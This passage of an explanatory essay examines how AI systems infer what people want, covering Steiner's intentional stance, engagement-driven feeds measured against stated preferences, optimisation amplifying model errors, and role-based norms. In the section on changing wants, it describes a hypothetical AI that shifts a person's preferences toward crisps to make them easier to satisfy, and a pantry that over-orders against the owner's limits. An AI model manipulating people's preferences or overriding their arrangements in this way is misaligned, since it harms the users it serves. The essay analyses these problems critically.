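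Steiner also objected that an assistance game assumes the AI's evidence comes from an agent its designers have already picked out, but everything around the person affects that evidence too. A shopping account may record the wants of two parents and a teenager, along with the effects of a supermarket's special offers. An AI that can model all of this may not end up with an agent that corresponds to one human being.

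### Describing wants as people do

Steiner responded by proposing the *artificial intentional stance*, in which an AI would have a way of thinking about people that resembles how they think about each other, in addition to whatever model predicts the world best. The two may differ a lot. The most accurate model of the person in the kitchen might be a long formula involving salt, sleep and the distance to the packet. A friend would say the person wants to eat better but gives in when tired. The friend's description might correctly predict what the person does on fewer evenings, but the person can understand it and object to it.

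A special rule that labels humans as agents wouldn't be enough. Suppose someone wants to eat a strawberry. "Eat" and "strawberry" are also human-scale concepts, and an AI that represented the strawberry only as an arrangement of molecules couldn't identify what the person wanted. The AI would therefore have to describe much of the world in terms of what people can do with it.

It is hard to see how to train such a model, because rewarding it for accurate predictions would only turn it back into the best predictive model. Steiner also doubted that an AI would find the human way of thinking by searching for efficient descriptions, because people have used different psychological theories at different times. The AI would need people to provide information about how they describe each other, and its designers would have to connect that description to how it chooses actions.

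In 2019 Steiner joked about solving AI safety by asking GPT-2, an early language model, what the human wants. Today's assistants answer that question fairly well, as the modestly positive ratings in the study by Sapkota and colleagues also suggest. They learned much of the vocabulary Steiner had in mind by training on huge amounts of writing in which people explain one another's wants.

Describing a want well is different from acting on it. Steiner warned that a system can hold a decent conversation without using the intentional stance to choose what it does. Developers also train assistants on people's choices between answers, and those choices reflect people's biases, as Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out about ChatGPT in *Human bias in algorithm design*. An AI that copies how people describe each other will also copy their disagreements, such as the one between the doctor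 and the friend over the crisps.

In a small experiment reported in *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that acts on such descriptions in YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user might write that they want more science facts and fewer video-game clips. The extension expands this into a written list, asks about borderline videos while the user is watching, and adds or removes videos. It also simulates viewing that fits the list, so that YouTube's own algorithm responds as if the user acted on their considered wants.

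Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some used the full system, and the others had to remember to update their preferences and start the adjustment themselves. Wanted videos made up 49.3 per cent of the feeds in the first group and 20.3 per cent in the second. They took up 58.7 per cent of the first group's viewing time and 21.0 per cent of the second's. The viewing times are encouraging, because people who say they want science facts might still have skipped them. But the groups were small, and the full system kept reminding people of their goals, so it may have strengthened the preferences it was serving.

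### Predicting behaviour and inferring a mental state

The smart pantry shows what can happen without such a description. In the full version of the example, the owner can't resist Doritos, so they limit themselves to keeping a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the owner always finishes them, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very accurately throughout, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

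Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*, meaning that the designers care about a mental state but have data only on the behaviour it helps to produce. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander knows only when echoes return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances, however many echoes there are. Similarly, the pantry's designers need a theory of how wants lead to eating.

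The problem also affects machines that imitate experts. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained to predict their diagnoses will also learn the errors they make when tired, although the hospital wants their best judgement. Most people agree on what counts as a mistaken diagnosis, and a later test can sometimes confirm it, but the pantry's designers have no equivalent test.

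Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked for the effects of this problem on Facebook. They expected an algorithm to misread people more when it learns from quick, automatic behaviour than from careful choices. They first tested this in the laboratory, where 981 people chose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some people had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. They repeated the experiment with 753 white men.

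| Favouritism towards the chooser's own group | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: extra chance of choosing the film | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| First experiment: places higher in the algorithm's ranking | about 1 | 2.7 |
| Second experiment: extra chance of choosing the film | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Second experiment: places higher in the algorithm's ranking | 1.9 | 3.3 |

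The first experiment fits the theory well, but the second supports it less clearly because the men's own choices showed no significant favouritism, whether or not they were rushed. The algorithm still favoured their group, and more so after learning from rushed choices. A ranking can turn a small average difference into a visible one, because it groups similar choices and ignores much of the variation between them.

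The researchers then examined Facebook itself. They had 662 American users share their screens and rate friends' posts among the first 60 items in their news feed, from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Facebook placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. Among 436 users, the researchers detected no such gap in friend suggestions, which people say they consider more carefully. A study of 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, gave similar results, with a news feed gap of 1.11 positions.

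This is good evidence that the feed departs from what users say they want, in a direction few of them would endorse. It is weaker evidence that automatic behaviour is the cause, because the two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways, and the researchers asked how familiar people were with each suggested friend, not how much they wanted to add them. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can know for certain what someone's true preferences are.

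### What people say they want from a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made a more direct comparison. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would reply or linger. For each tweet, the researchers asked the user whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

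Users liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose only slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so someone who judged the algorithm by time spent would conclude that it was serving users well.

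Angry replies can be an especially poor guide for an algorithm that infers what users want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts ran against theirs, with a correlation of −0.15.

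Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies matched them poorly, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to object, the algorithm treats evidence against a want as evidence for it. This corresponds to a negative *b* in the kitchen example. However, Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

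Asking people directly isn't a complete remedy. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The Facebook study had found that stated preferences reduced favouritism, so perhaps people favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race. Another possible explanation is that there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been polite tweets from opponents. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults' own selections didn't reduce their exposure to opposing views. Those selections differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random ones did.

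How people are asked also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56 per cent of posts in feeds based on an interview about what they wanted, compared with 50 per cent in an ordinary feed. Feeds based on a structured form that people filled in themselves did not reliably do better than the ordinary feed. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining what people say with how they behave, since people often know which of two things they prefer without being able to explain why.

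Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of people and using the answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. A survey might show that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't. The pantry could then interpret an empty packet differently in the two households. This seems clearly better than counting packets, but it still assumes that a considered answer is better evidence of what someone wants than an impulsive choice. That assumption is easier to accept for Doritos than for decisions about how to spend one's life.

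### How optimisation magnifies errors

A model of someone's wants can be accurate enough for ordinary help but fail when a powerful AI pursues those wants much further. Scott Alexander explains one reason in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life*. Two traits can be closely correlated across a population and still diverge at the extremes. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip probably doesn't have the strongest arms.

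The same happens when an AI searches for the option with the highest score in its model. Suppose the model's scores and the true values both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, which would be very good for a model of a person. The table gives the average result when the AI picks the highest-scoring option.

| Options searched | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | Overestimate |
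|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

The overestimate grows because an option can rank first partly on merit and partly because the model overrates it. In this example, the person still benefits from a wider search, but less than the AI predicts.

The problem is worse if the relation between the model and the person's wants changes outside the familiar range. Suppose that *n* packets of crisps a week are really worth 4*n* − *n*² to the pantry's owner, so one packet is worth 3 and two are worth 4. A pantry with data only from weeks with no packets or one packet might model every packet as worth 3. It would then predict that eight packets are worth 24, when they are really worth −32. The model fits all the pantry's data, but the pantry's own purchases take the owner outside the range where the model is accurate.

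Both calculations assume that there is a true value that the model could get wrong. Alexander's point applies even if there isn't one. Happiness can mean being satisfied with one's life or often feeling cheerful, and people rarely need to choose between these meanings in ordinary use. But the countries that score highest on one aren't those that score highest on the other. Similarly, an AI that wants someone to enjoy their food and an AI that wants them to be healthy might cook much the same dinners most weeks. If each could redesign the person's whole life, the results would probably be very different, and the person's reactions to past dinners might support either aim.

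A developer could respond by limiting how far the AI optimises, for instance by keeping it to choices similar to those it has seen people welcome. That would protect the pantry's owner from eight packets a week, but it would also prevent the AI from finding unfamiliar options the owner would love. The developer would therefore give up some of the benefit of a capable AI.

### AIs that change the wants they model

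So far, the person's wants have stayed the same while the AI tried to satisfy them. But someone who eats crisps every night for a year may come to like them more. Suppose the person now values an apple at 6 and crisps at 4. A year of apples would leave these values unchanged, but a year of crisps would lower the apple's value to 2 and raise the crisps' value to 9.

| What the AI serves for a year | Value of the last evening by the original wants | Value of the last evening by the resulting wants |
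|---|---|---|
| Apples | 6 | 6 |
| Crisps | 4 | 9 |

An AI that maximises how well a person's wants are satisfied at the time has a reason to serve them crisps and make them easier to please. If it always goes by their original wants, it avoids this, but it would also have to resist changes that people value, such as learning to enjoy vegetables. It could ask the person at the end of the year, but they would probably approve of what had happened, whichever way their wants had changed.

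Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They let the AI's actions change the reward function and compared eight definitions of what the AI should then aim for. All eight either permitted influence that seems undesirable or made the AI too cautious, and they concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. This fits the table, where measuring the person's wants more accurately at either time wouldn't determine which wants should count.

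It is less clear how much existing systems change what people want. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence, from narrow areas, that recommendations alter preferences and reduce the variety of what people see and buy. They also describe an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the users spent 22 per cent less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being. This suggests that some of their earlier use was a habit Facebook had helped to maintain.

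Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' hostility towards the other political side over periods of up to three months. That study couldn't detect slower changes, such as writers producing angrier posts because the algorithms reward such posts. The algorithms also influence which accounts people follow, so even the chronological feed that researchers use as a neutral comparison contains some of the algorithms' earlier effects.

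### Norms for an assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than aim to satisfy people's preferences. They think the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A pharmacist, for example, doesn't need to discover a customer's deepest desires. The pharmacist fills the prescription, warns about side effects, and refuses to sell some things however much the customer wants them.

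The standard for the smart pantry might be to keep buying the usual groceries and to ask before buying more of anything the owner has been limiting. This would have protected the arrangement about small bags without anyone having to decide whether the owner *really* wanted Doritos. A rule against encouraging people to want more of a product would also solve part of the influence problem, even if nobody could say which of the person's wants should count.

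However, an AI that follows a role still needs a model of what people want. An assistant told to "get something nice for dinner" has to know what the person finds nice. Existing norms can also permit the harm that people hope to avoid. A shopkeeper is allowed to sell as many packets as a customer will buy, so a pantry that followed the shopkeeper's norms would do no better than the one in the example.

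People would also have to agree on the standards. Epstein and colleagues ask whether a feed should reflect the values of its designers, the average user or each individual user, and people negotiating the standards would have to answer the same question. It may be easier to answer than the question of what a person really wants. People who disagree about whether the craving or the resolution is the person's real desire could still agree that a pantry should ask before switching to large bags.

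### Reversible choices and permanent ones

How much these disagreements matter depends on what the AI is deciding. A behavioural model can guide a choice fairly safely if the choice resembles many earlier ones and the person will soon notice an error and can undo it. The table applies these conditions to several examples.

| Choice | When the person would notice an error | Cost of undoing it | Reasonable guide |
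|---|---|---|---|
| Route to a known address | Within minutes | A short detour | Past behaviour |
| Weekly groceries | Within days | A little money | Past behaviour, with limits set by the person |
| Social media feed | Perhaps never, unless someone asks | Lost hours | Behaviour checked against considered answers |
| Retirement savings | Perhaps after decades | Often impossible to recover in full | The person's informed decision |
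| Treatment that changes what someone wants | Perhaps never, because the new wants may approve of it | Perhaps impossible | The person's decision beforehand, within agreed norms |

The savings example comes from Morewedge and colleagues. People save more when an employer takes contributions out of future pay rises than when it takes them out of present pay. An algorithm that learned from the first arrangement would infer that people want to save a lot, while one that learned from the second would infer that they want to save little. A mistake about a bag of crisps affects one evening, but someone who follows the wrong recommendation about savings for 30 years can't start again.

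Steiner and a realist about desires could both use the same route planner, but they would give different advice about how an AI should handle a permanent choice. If there is a fact about what the person really wants, it makes sense for the AI to wait and gather more evidence. Without such a fact, more evidence may never settle the matter, and the AI should explain the options and let the person decide, for instance after the reflection that reflective equilibrium requires. On either view, the AI could begin by finding out what the person knows and has considered.

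Waiting can also be harmful. Someone who spends ten years deciding how much to save loses ten years of contributions, and an assistant that asks about every apple is little use. People can also misjudge what is reversible. One bad post is easy to scroll past, so for years social media feeds seemed like a safe place to let an algorithm learn from whatever people clicked.
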